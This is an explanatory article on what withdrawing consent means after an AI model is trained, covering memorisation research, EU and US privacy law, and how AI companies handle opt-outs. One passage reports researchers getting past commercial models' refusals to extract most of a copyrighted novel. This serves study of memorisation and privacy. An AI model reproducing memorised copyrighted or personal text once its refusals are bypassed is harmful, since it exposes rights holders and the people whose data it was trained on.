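# Withdrawing consent after an AI model is trained, and what is owed to changing preferences

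## What does it mean to withdraw consent from a model that has already been trained?

Withdrawing consent means taking back permission. In AI, that permission usually concerns training. A person lets a company use their conversations, photographs or writing to build a model, and later wants that use to end. If they change their mind before training starts, the company can leave the material out. Once the model exists, the request is much harder to interpret, because the company holds both the material and a model it helped to shape, and deleting the material does not change the model.

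An invented case will serve as the running example. In March, a chatbot user agrees to let the company train on her conversations, and it uses 200 of them to train its next model, which it releases in May. In June, she changes her mind and withdraws her consent. The original use was not wrong, because the company had asked her openly and she had agreed.

### How text turns into weights

A chatbot of this kind runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. Tokens are short chunks of text, often a common word or part of a longer one, and engineers convert text into them before training. The model consists mostly of numbers called weights, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes learning as a long series of slight adjustments to them. The software gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next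 token. The software compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable.

Let w stand for all the model's weights and L for its error on the current batch of text. One training step replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where ∇L(w) is the direction in which the error grows fastest and η is a small number that sets the length of the step. Training repeats this step across a very large amount of text. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* puts the company's datasets at trillions of tokens. If the user's 200 chats average 1,000 tokens each, which is a reasonable guess, together they make up one five-millionth of a single trillion tokens.

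Her part is spread across the model's weights. Each training step adjusts a great many weights at once in response to a batch of text from many sources, so the influence of each document is mixed with that of countless others. *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, Shrishak's 2024 report for the body that coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, explains why these influences are hard to trace. The best available methods only estimate a record's effect, and they require a lot of computation. Training is also partly random, for instance in the order of the text, so two runs on identical data can produce different weights.

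The hardest obstacle is that training is cumulative. Even if the company had logged the exact adjustment that one of her chats caused, subtracting it in June would not remove the chat's influence, because the software calculated every later adjustment from weights that the chat had already changed.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls the text-prediction stage pre-training. It follows this with post-training, in which people rate the model's answers and the company trains it further towards the answers they prefer. Under its notice on model training, Anthropic may use personal data at any of these stages, including chats from users who agreed. When training ends, the weights are a finished file. In 2024 the programmer Simon Willison quoted an Anthropic engineer who described a static file that tens of thousands of identical servers load and never alter. Chatting with the model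 does not change that file. Switching off the setting that allows training on chats does not change it either, and can only affect what goes into later models.

### How much of the text survives

OpenAI says its models do not retain copies of their training data, though it concedes that they may occasionally repeat widely quoted content. This seems a fair description of what happens to the average document, but it does not fit the measurements as a general statement.

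Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes two terms that people often confuse. Memorisation means that a specific piece of training text is in the model's weights in some form, and extraction means that the model reproduces that text in its output. A model can only reproduce text it has memorised, but it may have memorised a good deal that nobody can get it to reproduce. To count as evidence, the matching passage must be long, usually at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

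The length matters because of how the probabilities multiply. A common test gives the model 50 tokens from a book and asks how likely it is to continue with the next 50 exactly. That probability is the product of 50 separate ones:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce a 50-token passage only about once in 200 tries, since 0.9⁵⁰ is roughly 0.5%. Ordinary fluency doesn't produce a high probability of reproducing a passage that long.

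Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, ran this test on the full text of 200 books, using 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. Passages with at least a 1% chance of exact reproduction covered about 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and passages with at least a 50% chance covered 43%. Prompted with the first few words of the first chapter, the model generated a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page book. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta, coverage stayed below 0.4% in every model.

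The average for Llama 3.1 70B, over random passages from the collection that contained these books, was about 0.6%, yet the model had memorised the whole of *1984*. People can therefore learn almost nothing from such an average about whether a model has kept their own text.

Commercial models usually have more safeguards than downloadable ones. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. When simply asked to continue the text, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the same Harry Potter book and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, counting only long, nearly word-for-word stretches. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, but when the researchers got past the refusals, they recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. These models are now old, and the test leaned towards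 the worst case because the researchers mostly chose books that Llama was already known to have memorised. Even so, most of their attempts extracted 10% of a book or less.

A good enough model might reproduce such passages by guessing predictable text rather than by memorising it. To separate the two, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cutoff. For continuations of 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the passages it had trained on, but the same test also flagged 1.84% of unseen passages, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be predictability. At 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so predictability could account for only about a twentieth.

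The same researchers then compared books with later books by the same writers, and the gap between memorisation and extraction became very wide. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, meaning that it gave those passages higher probabilities than anything comparable in the unseen book. Only 12.3% of the novel would come out word for word within 100,000 tries. The least probable of the memorised passages would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. A company could therefore truthfully promise that no customer will ever see a certain passage, even though the weights still encode it. Whether that promise would satisfy someone who withdrew consent depends on whether she wanted the passage kept from customers or removed from the model.

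Some reported figures are higher than these, and some of them are questionable. The paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that models given extra training on novels could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper argues that this measurement is invalid because it counts matches of only five words, pools them over a hundred attempts per excerpt, and uses prompts that contain a detailed summary of the excerpt being tested. Cooper does accept some of the paper's longest passages, which are hundreds of words long, as genuine extraction.

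### What about 200 private chats?

*Harry Potter* is a poor guide to the user's chats because people quote and copy it all over the web, while her conversations presumably exist nowhere else. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of repetition by planting known texts up to 256 times each in the training data of small models. How well a model memorised a text depended on how often the text appeared relative to the size of the corpus. The finished model had lost texts planted only in the first quarter of training, and it remembered those planted only in the last quarter better than those spread throughout.

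Some of the planted texts were chat logs under random usernames. Given a description of the person behind a chat, the larger model picked the right username out of ten at best 34% of the time, and that was for chats that appeared 64 times in its training data. When it was given the username and had to pick the description, it did little better than chance. This evidence suggests that an ordinary chat included once in training is fairly safe from word-for-word reproduction. The comparison with commercial models is rough, because they are bigger, which increases memorisation, and they train on far more text, which reduces it.

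Short personal details are more worrying than whole conversations. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, trained small models on text containing email addresses that each occurred exactly once, and some of the addresses could still be extracted. Others became extractable only after the model had trained on similar-looking text. In one experiment there were 177 of these, and all but 10 stopped being extractable when the researchers removed the overlapping names from the later text and trained again. Removing some people's addresses and retraining could also expose addresses belonging to other people, so one person's withdrawal can affect someone else's privacy.

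The stage of training also matters. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found that open models readily repeat material from post-training, often with small changes such as different numbers in a maths question. By the researchers' estimate, tests that look for matching strings undercounted this repetition by a factor of at least ten. Their own measure, similarity of meaning, can overcount, because two maths exercises of a common type will resemble each other whether or not the model copied anything. If the user's chats went into post-training, though, a search for her exact sentences might miss a close paraphrase.

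### Where the chats are in June

Withdrawal is easiest to understand for the stored dataset, because it consists of ordinary records that a company can delete if it can find them. The dataset can also outlive the model, since Anthropic says it may reuse the material to train newer versions.

Finding the records may be hard. Anthropic separates permitted chats from the user's ID before it uses them. OpenAI deletes cleared chats within 30 days unless it keeps them for legal or security reasons or has already de-identified them and disconnected them from the account. Removing these links protects the user from anyone who browses the training data, but it could also mean that when she writes in June, the company has no simple way to tell which 200 chats were hers.

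The second place is the model's weights, which contain no records to delete. Any influence her chats still have there is mixed in with everything else the model learned and is probably faint, though it may include a memorised phone number.

The product built around the weights may also hold her words in forms that have nothing to do with training. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists search indexes, caches and long-term memories among the places where information can survive. If the chatbot keeps a memory of past conversations, it can look up and mention her sister's illness in June, even if the weights have been perfectly cleaned. The product can also stop showing something that the weights still encode. Xu and colleagues insist that deleting a record, blocking an answer and removing an influence are different outcomes, each of which needs its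 own proof. A company that reports "we have deleted your data" may have done only one of them.

### Who might ask

The user in the example is the clearest case because she gave permission and can take it back. Real users' consent is often less clear. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that Claude's consumer service used to train on chats only if users switched the setting on, and that from September 2025 it could do so unless they switched it off. Anthropic's training notice describes such users as having "opted into" the use. Some surely did, but others may never have looked at the setting, and it is a stretch to say that they consented as the user in the example did.

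If a company collected someone's public posts from the web, that person never gave permission and so has none to withdraw. They can object instead, and this difference affects what the law offers them. They might also opt out, using a setting or notice to ask a company not to train on certain material, usually from then on. Anthropic's web crawler respects the standard file that websites use to refuse automated visitors, but the site's owner controls that file, not someone who posted on its forum ten years ago.

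The 200 books in the 2025 study came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles, and nobody had asked the writers for permission. Other rights holders do negotiate. OpenAI has partnerships with publishers and with education nonprofits such as Khan Academy. A partner that wants to leave can consult its contract, which may say what happens to models trained while the agreement was in force. Chatbot users are in no position to negotiate such a clause.

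One person's data can also contain information about other people. Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* raises the case of siblings who share much of their DNA, where one agrees to its use and the other asks for deletion. The user's chats pose a milder version of this problem. If she wrote about her sister's illness, her sister has an interest in what the model learned but never had the option to turn off training on those chats.

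### What the company could do

When the June message arrives, the company has roughly six options, and it can combine several of them. Researchers call the records whose influence must be removed the "forget set" (here, the 200 chats) and everything that stays in use the "retain set".

- It can stop using her chats from now on, which keeps them out of future models and leaves the May model as it is.
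- It can delete the 200 chats from the stored dataset, if it can find them, so that no later training run picks them up again.
- It can retrain from the beginning on the retain set alone, which produces the retrained reference, the model against which researchers judge every other kind of removal.
- It can try to unlearn the chats, adjusting the weights of the May model until it comes close to the retrained reference without the expense of a full new run.
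- It can put an output filter around the model, software that blocks answers containing her details while the weights stay the same.
- It can withdraw the May model from service, for everyone.

The last option is probably absurd for a single user's 200 chats, but it is less so in copyright cases. Cooper and colleagues point out that copyright law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies, and that a model which has memorised enough of a book might count as one. Shrishak regards retraining as the effective option, but warns that it becomes very expensive for large models. Retraining is also possible only if the company still has the rest of the training data.

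The ratings people give in post-training also reflect their preferences at a particular time, and a developer who trains a model on them fixes those preferences in its weights. If people's values later change, the developer faces a larger and vaguer version of the June request, because the model already in use reflects something they no longer want.

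## What does the law require when consent is withdrawn after training?

The law gives the user in the running example a fairly clear claim over her stored chats and a doubtful one over the model. The extent of each claim depends on where she lives and whether the company relied on her permission at all. If she lives in Lyon, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. In the United States, which has no general federal privacy law, her position would depend on her state and on whether the company had kept its promises to her.

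### Withdrawing and objecting under the GDPR

Anyone who uses personal data in the EU needs one of the six legal grounds listed in Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent is one, and another is "legitimate interest", which allows a company to use data without consent if it has a genuine purpose and needs the data for it, and if the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh that purpose.

The company in the example asked for consent, so Article 7(3) governs the June message. The user can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and the company must make withdrawing as easy as agreeing was. But everything the company did with her chats before June based on her consent stays lawful, including the training run that produced the May model.

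She can demand that the company stop the processing she consented to, and Article 17(1)(b) also requires it to erase the data if no other legal ground covers them. The company can keep the conversations in her account history until she deletes them, because providing the service she signed up for is a separate legal ground. The copies in the training set relied only on her consent, so the company must erase them.

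In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), for which Shrishak wrote, treats it as unfair to ask people for permission and then switch to another legal ground when that permission fails. On this view, a company could not respond to a withdrawal by claiming a legitimate interest in training on the data.

Most people whose data went into a large model have no consent to withdraw under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, because nobody asked for it. A developer that collects billions of web pages has no practical way to ask everyone who appears in them. Consent is also a poor fit for a model that is hard to change, since anyone can revoke it at any time. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that AI providers often rely on legitimate interest already, although the law on this is disputed. In May 2025 a higher regional court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from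 relying on legitimate interest to train on its adult users' public posts. Settings that are on by default usually rely on legitimate interest too, because the GDPR requires a clear affirmative act for consent, and leaving a setting unchanged does not qualify.

People in this position can object under Article 21, which is a weaker right. They must give grounds relating to their particular situation, and the company can refuse if it shows compelling reasons that override theirs. The company has to erase the data only if the objection succeeds.

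### Does the model contain her data?

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so the user's rights apply to the model's weights only if the weights contain personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's privacy regulator argued that language models do not store personal data. On that view, she could ask the company to delete her chats and correct its chatbot's answers, but her rights would not cover the model itself.

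The EDPB rejected this as a general rule five months later, in its Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and an insignificant likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident. Regulators must judge each model separately and consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

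The words "reasonably likely" can affect whether the law treats memorised text as present in a model. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found some passages in Llama's weights that would take far more attempts to extract than anyone is likely to make. Unless there is an easier way to extract them, the law may treat these passages as absent even though they are measurably there. That reasoning would not apply to a phone number that appears after a few hundred prompts.

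In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), the French privacy regulator, CNIL, considers that large language models generally contain personal data, especially about public figures. This brings the model under the GDPR, but it doesn't show that the model contains anything about a particular user in Lyon. CNIL accepts that developers cannot, in general, find everything a model has memorised about one person. It recommends that they keep a set of test prompts for requests from individuals and let the person supply more. The user may therefore have to work out for herself which prompts make the model reproduce her chats. If the tests are inconclusive, the company should tell her that the model may still have memorised some of her data.

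Two courts considered a related question in copyright law in November 2025, a week apart, and reached results that look contradictory.

The High Court in London ruled first, on Getty Images' claim against Stability AI, maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its complaint about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge disagreed because the model's weights had never stored Getty's photographs.

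The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, showed that OpenAI's models reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The Regional Court concluded from this that the lyrics were fixed in the weights, and held that this was copying regardless of what the chatbot later displayed. Germany's copyright exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI, because it covers copies made to analyse texts, and the court did not consider the memorised lyrics to be such copies.

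The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Getty argued that a model made by copying pictures was an infringing copy whether or not its weights contained them, and it did not try to prove that they did. GEMA could present the model's outputs as evidence. Because models memorise so unevenly, both courts could be right about the facts before them. Both rulings are first-instance copyright decisions and don't bind a privacy regulator. Still, the Munich court's reasoning that a model contains a text if people can extract it with ordinary effort is close to the EDPB's.

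### What a company has to do about it

Under CNIL's guidance, the user's request can fail at the first step. A company does not have to keep identifying details in a dataset just so people can withdraw later, if it told them so and they agreed on that understanding. If the screen she saw in March said her chats would lose their link to her account, the company can truthfully answer in June that it doesn't know which ones were hers. It must let her help find them, for instance by sending a username or a file. But a company that cannot identify people also need not keep the training data just to answer such requests, and without the data it cannot retrain.

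If the company does find her data in the model, CNIL looks at proportionality. It considers how sensitive the data are and what harm could follow if the model revealed them or made false claims, such as wrongly describing someone as a criminal or as dead. It weighs these risks against the burden on the company, including the computing, money and staff needed for retraining and its environmental impact.

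Two of its examples have opposite outcomes. In one, a public figure asks a developer to erase them from a language model that draws on many public sources and correctly describes their official functions. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse. In the other, a company has trained a model for insurers on real claims, and did not make the model anonymous because that would have hurt performance. A claimant discovers that the model outputs the financial settlement of their case in response to certain questions. The company must in principle offer a solution, even though the claimant had not objected to being in the training data.

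The user is a private person like the claimant, but the chatbot has not revealed any of her data. She would have a strong case for some remedy if it started giving strangers her phone number. But if she can show only that her data had a faint influence on the weights, she will probably lose because of the cost of retraining.

It is unclear whether cost should count here at all. The balancing makes sense for objections because Article 21 lets a company put forward overriding reasons, but Article 7(3) has no such provision for withdrawn consent. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims, but none for expense. On a strict reading, a company has no legal ground to keep running a model with her data in it after June, however much the alternative costs. Although CNIL lists withdrawal among the rights people can exercise on models, it applies proportionality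 to requests about models generally, an approach a court might not follow.

The company has one month to respond. It can take two more if the request is complex or the company has many to handle, as long as it tells the person who made the request. CNIL allows the company to collect requests and handle them together in a periodic retraining. If the next retraining falls after the deadline, the company can filter the model's answers in the meantime.

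CNIL ranks retraining above filtering because only retraining removes data from the model. A company may rely on filters if retraining is disproportionate, temporarily or permanently, but it must show that they work and can't be bypassed. That is hard to show, given how much of *Harry Potter* Ahmed and colleagues recovered from a model that had at first refused. CNIL also prefers general rules against giving out personal data over a blacklist of people who have complained. A blacklist can change the pattern of a model's answers enough to help an attacker use membership inference, a statistical test, to find out whether a listed person's data was in the training set.

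CNIL warns companies that they may later have to grant requests they can refuse now, as techniques for unlearning and for identifying people in models improve. It would therefore be worth challenging a refusal again after a year or two.

### The EU's proposed change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The part that delays some of the AI Act's rules is already in force, but the part that would amend the GDPR, including by adding an article on AI, is not. Ambassadors from the EU's national governments agreed a common position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*).

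Its Article 88bis would let companies rely on legitimate interest instead of consent when they process personal data to develop or operate AI. Cornelißen explains that companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's, because that legal ground requires it. Many developers already rely on legitimate interest, and the article would write that practice into law.

The governments had opposed this in April, when Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported on a draft that explicitly rejected the new article. By October the article was back, along with a right to object under Article 21. Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that several governments had campaigned for this right.

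This offers the public less than the Commission's proposal, although it sounds like a gain. The proposal contained an unconditional right to object to AI training, so people would not have had to give reasons for objecting.

| | Must the person give a reason? | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing consent, Article 7(3) | No | No |
| Objecting, Article 21 | Yes | Yes, for compelling reasons |
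| Objecting to AI training, Commission's proposal | No | No |
| Objecting to AI training, Council's position | Yes, as under Article 21 | Yes, as under Article 21 |

The Council would leave Article 7(3) unchanged, so a company that asked for consent would still have to respect its withdrawal. But a company with a secure alternative to consent has less reason to ask for it. If the user's company had relied on legitimate interest from the start, her message in June would have been an objection. She would have had to explain what was particular about her situation, and saying that she had changed her mind might not have been enough.

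The Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow, but added an article on pseudonymised data, meaning records with names and other direct identifiers replaced. According to Cornelißen, such records would not count as personal data when held by a third party who cannot tell whom they describe. If the company shared her chats with another developer in that form, she might have no GDPR rights against that developer.

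The Council also has a rule for sensitive data that a company cannot remove. The GDPR generally prohibits using sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, without explicit consent or another specific exception. The new exception for AI would cover such data only if they were in the training material incidentally, not if the company set out to collect them. Cornelißen writes that a company that found sensitive data would have to delete them or, if this was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The Commission's version had excused companies from removing data when this took disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering a model.

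The user's messages about her sister's illness might well fall under this rule. Once the company had found them, it could delete them from the dataset fairly easily. If the model had memorised them, though, the law would allow suppression: the information could stay in the weights as long as the model didn't output it. CNIL treats suppression as a second-best measure that must be justified case by case. The Council would write it into the GDPR.

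The Austrian privacy group noyb, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, attacked the agreement two days later. Its *AI* (2026) calls the agreement "digital expropriation" and warns that companies could use chats and posts from decades ago, including those of people who were never their customers. It also claims that the law would automatically assume that a company's interest prevails. That claim is probably too strong if the balancing test survives, as Cornelißen believes it does, though a regulator might find it harder to rule against a use that the law names as legitimate.

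noyb makes a better point about the safeguards. It argues that the reference to Article 21 adds nothing, since people can object to processing under that article anyway. For training that rests on legitimate interest, this is correct. Cornelißen reads the text as extending the right to AI processing on any legal ground, which would be new, for instance where a company relies on a contract with its customer. Even so, it would be a small extension compared with the unconditional right that the Commission proposed.

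noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the deal, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against it, together with Austria and Estonia. Privacy does not seem to have been the German government's main concern. Cornelißen attributes the vote chiefly to worries about trade secrets, and Germany had earlier tried to exempt certain companies from the GDPR altogether.

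The European Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate with the Council. Stroebele Romero counts more than 1,500 amendments. The two members in charge of the file disagree sharply. The Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand rules out compromises on data protection, while her centre-right colleague Aura Salla wants deregulation and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies without it. The change was still a proposal on 26 November, when *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reported on a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland. Of these, 64% opposed the change, even though their employers would be among the companies that would no longer have to ask for consent.

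### Deleting whole models in the United States

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has in several cases made companies destroy models or algorithms they built with improperly obtained data.

The closest case to withdrawn consent is that of Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The company told users it would delete their photos and videos if they deactivated their accounts. According to the FTC, it kept them indefinitely until at least October 2019. It had also taken millions of faces from users' photos to develop facial recognition technology. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete deactivated users' photos and videos, along with any facial recognition models it had developed with Ever users' photos. Because the settlement required deleting entire models, nobody needed to trace one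 person's influence through the weights.

The FTC later used the same remedy against the makers of a weight-loss app for children and against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, alleging in each case that the company had broken the law. Like the user in the example, Everalbum's users had left and expected their data to go with them, but the company got into trouble for saying one thing and doing another. If a company asks openly, trains lawfully and never promises to remove anything from a finished model, the FTC has no obvious case when a user later changes her mind. It might have one if the company in the example falsely told the user in June that it had removed her data from the model.

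Such remedies can come years after the data was shared, as a more recent case shows. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that OkCupid did not tell users or let them opt out, and that the transfer broke its own privacy policy. The FTC announced a settlement with OkCupid and its parent company on 30 March 2026. On 7 April Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos, and it later told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them.

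The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and it is unclear whether anything obliged the company to delete the models. The settlement bars OkCupid for 20 years from misrepresenting its data practices but carries no fine. Twelve years had passed since the transfer, and Clarifai did not disclose how long it had used the models. It said it had not shared the data with third parties, but The Next Web points out that licensed or derived versions of the models could still exist elsewhere.

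The FTC may be losing interest in this remedy. On the day it announced the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deleting data and algorithms is among "the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, take the remark as a sign that the agency could abandon the remedy. One commissioner's comment is weak evidence of a change in policy, but the mild terms for OkCupid also suggest one.

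### California

If the user lived in California, she would not need to show that the company had deceived her. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask a business to delete personal information it collected from them, whether or not they consented to its use. The business normally has 45 days to respond and can extend this by another 45. AB 1008, an amendment in force since January 2025, clarifies that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it, so on paper a deletion request can apply to a model.

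Her chats would qualify, because she gave them to the company herself. Someone whose public posts a developer had scraped would have a much weaker claim, since the Act excludes much publicly available information. The business also has exceptions, including one for internal uses that a customer would reasonably expect. A company might argue that improving its model is such a use, but that would be hard to argue when the customer has just withdrawn permission for it.

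AB 1008 does not specify how a business should delete information from a model's weights. Its wording may even favour filtering the model's outputs, which is the cheaper method. If a model counts as holding her information because it can output it, a company could argue that a reliable filter removes that capability and leaves nothing to delete.

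## What do AI developers do today when someone opts out?

When a user switches off the training setting in a chatbot, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all stop training on her new chats, with some exceptions. None of their settings includes an offer to remove anything from a model the company has already trained. The companies differ in how they treat chats she wrote before opting out, and two of them don't make that treatment clear.

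### What the switch does at each company

Anthropic's help page for Claude users, *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, gives the clearest answer. Once a user turns the model improvement setting off, Anthropic won't train on her new chats and will leave her stored chats out of future training runs, but the stored chats remain in any run that has already started and in every finished model. Deleting chats is a separate step, though BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* reports that Anthropic keeps data for five years with the setting on and 30 days with it off.

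OpenAI promises less. *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that "new conversations" will stay out of training after an opt-out, but doesn't mention older ones. *Data controls in ChatGPT* says that switching the training setting off deletes nothing, and that the setting "continues to apply" to archived chats. This could mean that OpenAI checks the current setting before it trains on any saved chat, old or new, but it doesn't say so. A cautious user would also delete her old chats, though OpenAI may keep copies that it has already separated from her account.

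Google uses one setting, Keep activity, to control both training and chat history, so a user who opts her chats out of training also loses her record of new ones, along with Gemini's access to her Google Workspace files. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the company stores her later chats for 72 hours and does not train on them unless she sends feedback. Her earlier chats stay saved unless she chooses "Turn off and delete activity". That option does not delete chats that human reviewers have already seen, which Google disconnects from her account and keeps for up to three years.

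Google has a separate setting for audio and live video. Switching it on lets the company train on recordings it has already stored as well as new ones, but when a user switches it off, Google promises only to leave out future recordings. In the EU and UK, Google relies on consent for this use of recordings and on legitimate interest to improve its models with ordinary chats, so the recordings are the clearer case of withdrawn consent.

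Muse, Meta's AI agent that carries out tasks through a user's connected accounts, reached the EU on 7 December 2026. GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026) reports that the training setting is on by default, and that switching it off also keeps earlier interactions out of future development. Meta excludes all interactions containing private messages, such as emails, from training.

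But Fried (2026), in *Meta's new motto*, notes that some of Muse's privacy protections do not extend to Meta AI, the chatbot inside Facebook and Instagram. People in the EU and UK can send Meta an objection form instead. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, describes two Instagram users whose objections Meta approved. She also found that the options disappeared when she browsed from a US location. It is also unclear whether an objection covers conversations with Meta AI. Hamburg's privacy regulator told users in May 2025 that it did not, but in a copy of the form from the same year, Meta promises to leave out "your interactions with AI at Meta features" in future. Meta may have widened the form, or the regulator may have misread it.

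| Product | Position as of | Does switching off delete stored chats? | Can older chats go into later runs? | Runs already under way | Finished models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | August 2026 | Separate step; shorter retention, according to BGR | No | Chats stay in | Chats stay in |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | November 2026 | No | Unclear | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gemini (Google) | October 2026 | Only if the user also chooses deletion; reviewed chats remain | Unclear | Not covered in the explanation of the setting | Not covered in the explanation of the setting |
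| Muse (GeekRadar) | December 2026 | Separate controls | No | Not reported | Not reported |

Giving feedback can override an opt-out at three of these companies. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out clicks the thumbs-up button, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Google takes the last 24 hours of chats as context for feedback. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that when a user gives feedback, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years, unlinks it from the user's ID and may train on it. Few people who click thumbs-down to report a wrong answer are likely to think of it as a decision about training.

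Opt-outs also have security exceptions. Anthropic may train its internal safety models on chats that its safety systems have flagged. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users access for sensitive security work, even if those users have opted out.

### From March to June, and after

Suppose the company in the running example is Anthropic, and the user agrees to training in March. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reported that this permission covers new and resumed chats, so if she reopens an old conversation about her sister's illness to ask one more question, the whole conversation may be used for training. Her 200 chats go into the model released in May.

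She switches the setting off on 15 June. From that day Anthropic stops collecting her new chats for training and excludes the 200 old ones from future training runs. The May model stays as it is. If Anthropic began training its next model on 1 June, her chats stay in that model's training data too, even if it comes out in September. The first model trained without them would be one whose training began after 15 June, and she can't tell from the help page which one that will be.

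If she gave a thumbs-down in April, Anthropic may still have that conversation in its stored feedback, with her ID removed. The same may be true of any chat that its safety systems flagged.

The help page doesn't explain how Anthropic leaves out chats that it has already unlinked from her ID. Perhaps Anthropic builds each dataset from scratch, using only accounts where the setting is still on, so nobody has to trace the old copies. Either way, she cannot check that her chats were left out.

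### Is leaving the data out of later runs enough?

Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, defends this general approach in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*. Kota calls it prospective exclusion, which means the company drops a person's record from every future training run and does not change existing models. In Kota's version, privacy teams also delete the source data wherever they store it, which is more than the switches at OpenAI and Google do by themselves.

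The argument rests on what a company can prove. It can guarantee that a record is missing from the next dataset, and an auditor can check this. Unlearning, in Kota's view, is not yet reliable or verifiable enough to prove compliance. Retraining would work, but it would do little for the privacy of one person whose influence is spread over billions of weights. Kota attaches three conditions to the position: the training was lawful, the request comes from a single person, and tests show that the model is not memorising or leaking the data. If any condition fails, the company should consider a planned refresh of the model. Kota also concedes that no regulator has tested the position in an enforcement case.

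For 200 ordinary chats, this is a reasonable account of the privacy risk, given Wei and colleagues' results with planted chat logs. But the condition about leaks can only be checked by testing the model, and none of the four companies offers, as part of its training setting, to test for the data of a user who opts out. A short detail such as a phone number could remain in the model without the user or the company knowing.

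The condition about single requests is weaker than it looks, because people nearly always withdraw one at a time. If 100,000 users each withdrew as much text as the user in the example, their chats would total 2% of a trillion tokens, but a company could still give each of them the same answer.

The obvious reply to Kota is that the released model keeps the data's influence, and people go on using it. In *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), Hamburg's regulator (HmbBfDI) told Facebook and Instagram users that an objection works for future training but cannot reverse past training. A year earlier, it had argued that language models do not store personal data. The two positions are compatible, since text can affect a model's weights without the weights containing anything about an identifiable person. But together they mean that the regulator acknowledges an effect that, on its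 earlier view, the right to erasure does not cover.

The effect of opting out therefore depends largely on when someone does it. Meta promised in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (2024) that anyone who objected before training of its Llama models began would be left out of that round and later ones. The promise did not cover the current round for people who objected after training had started. Meta also published the weights of those models, so it could not have recalled copies that other people had downloaded.

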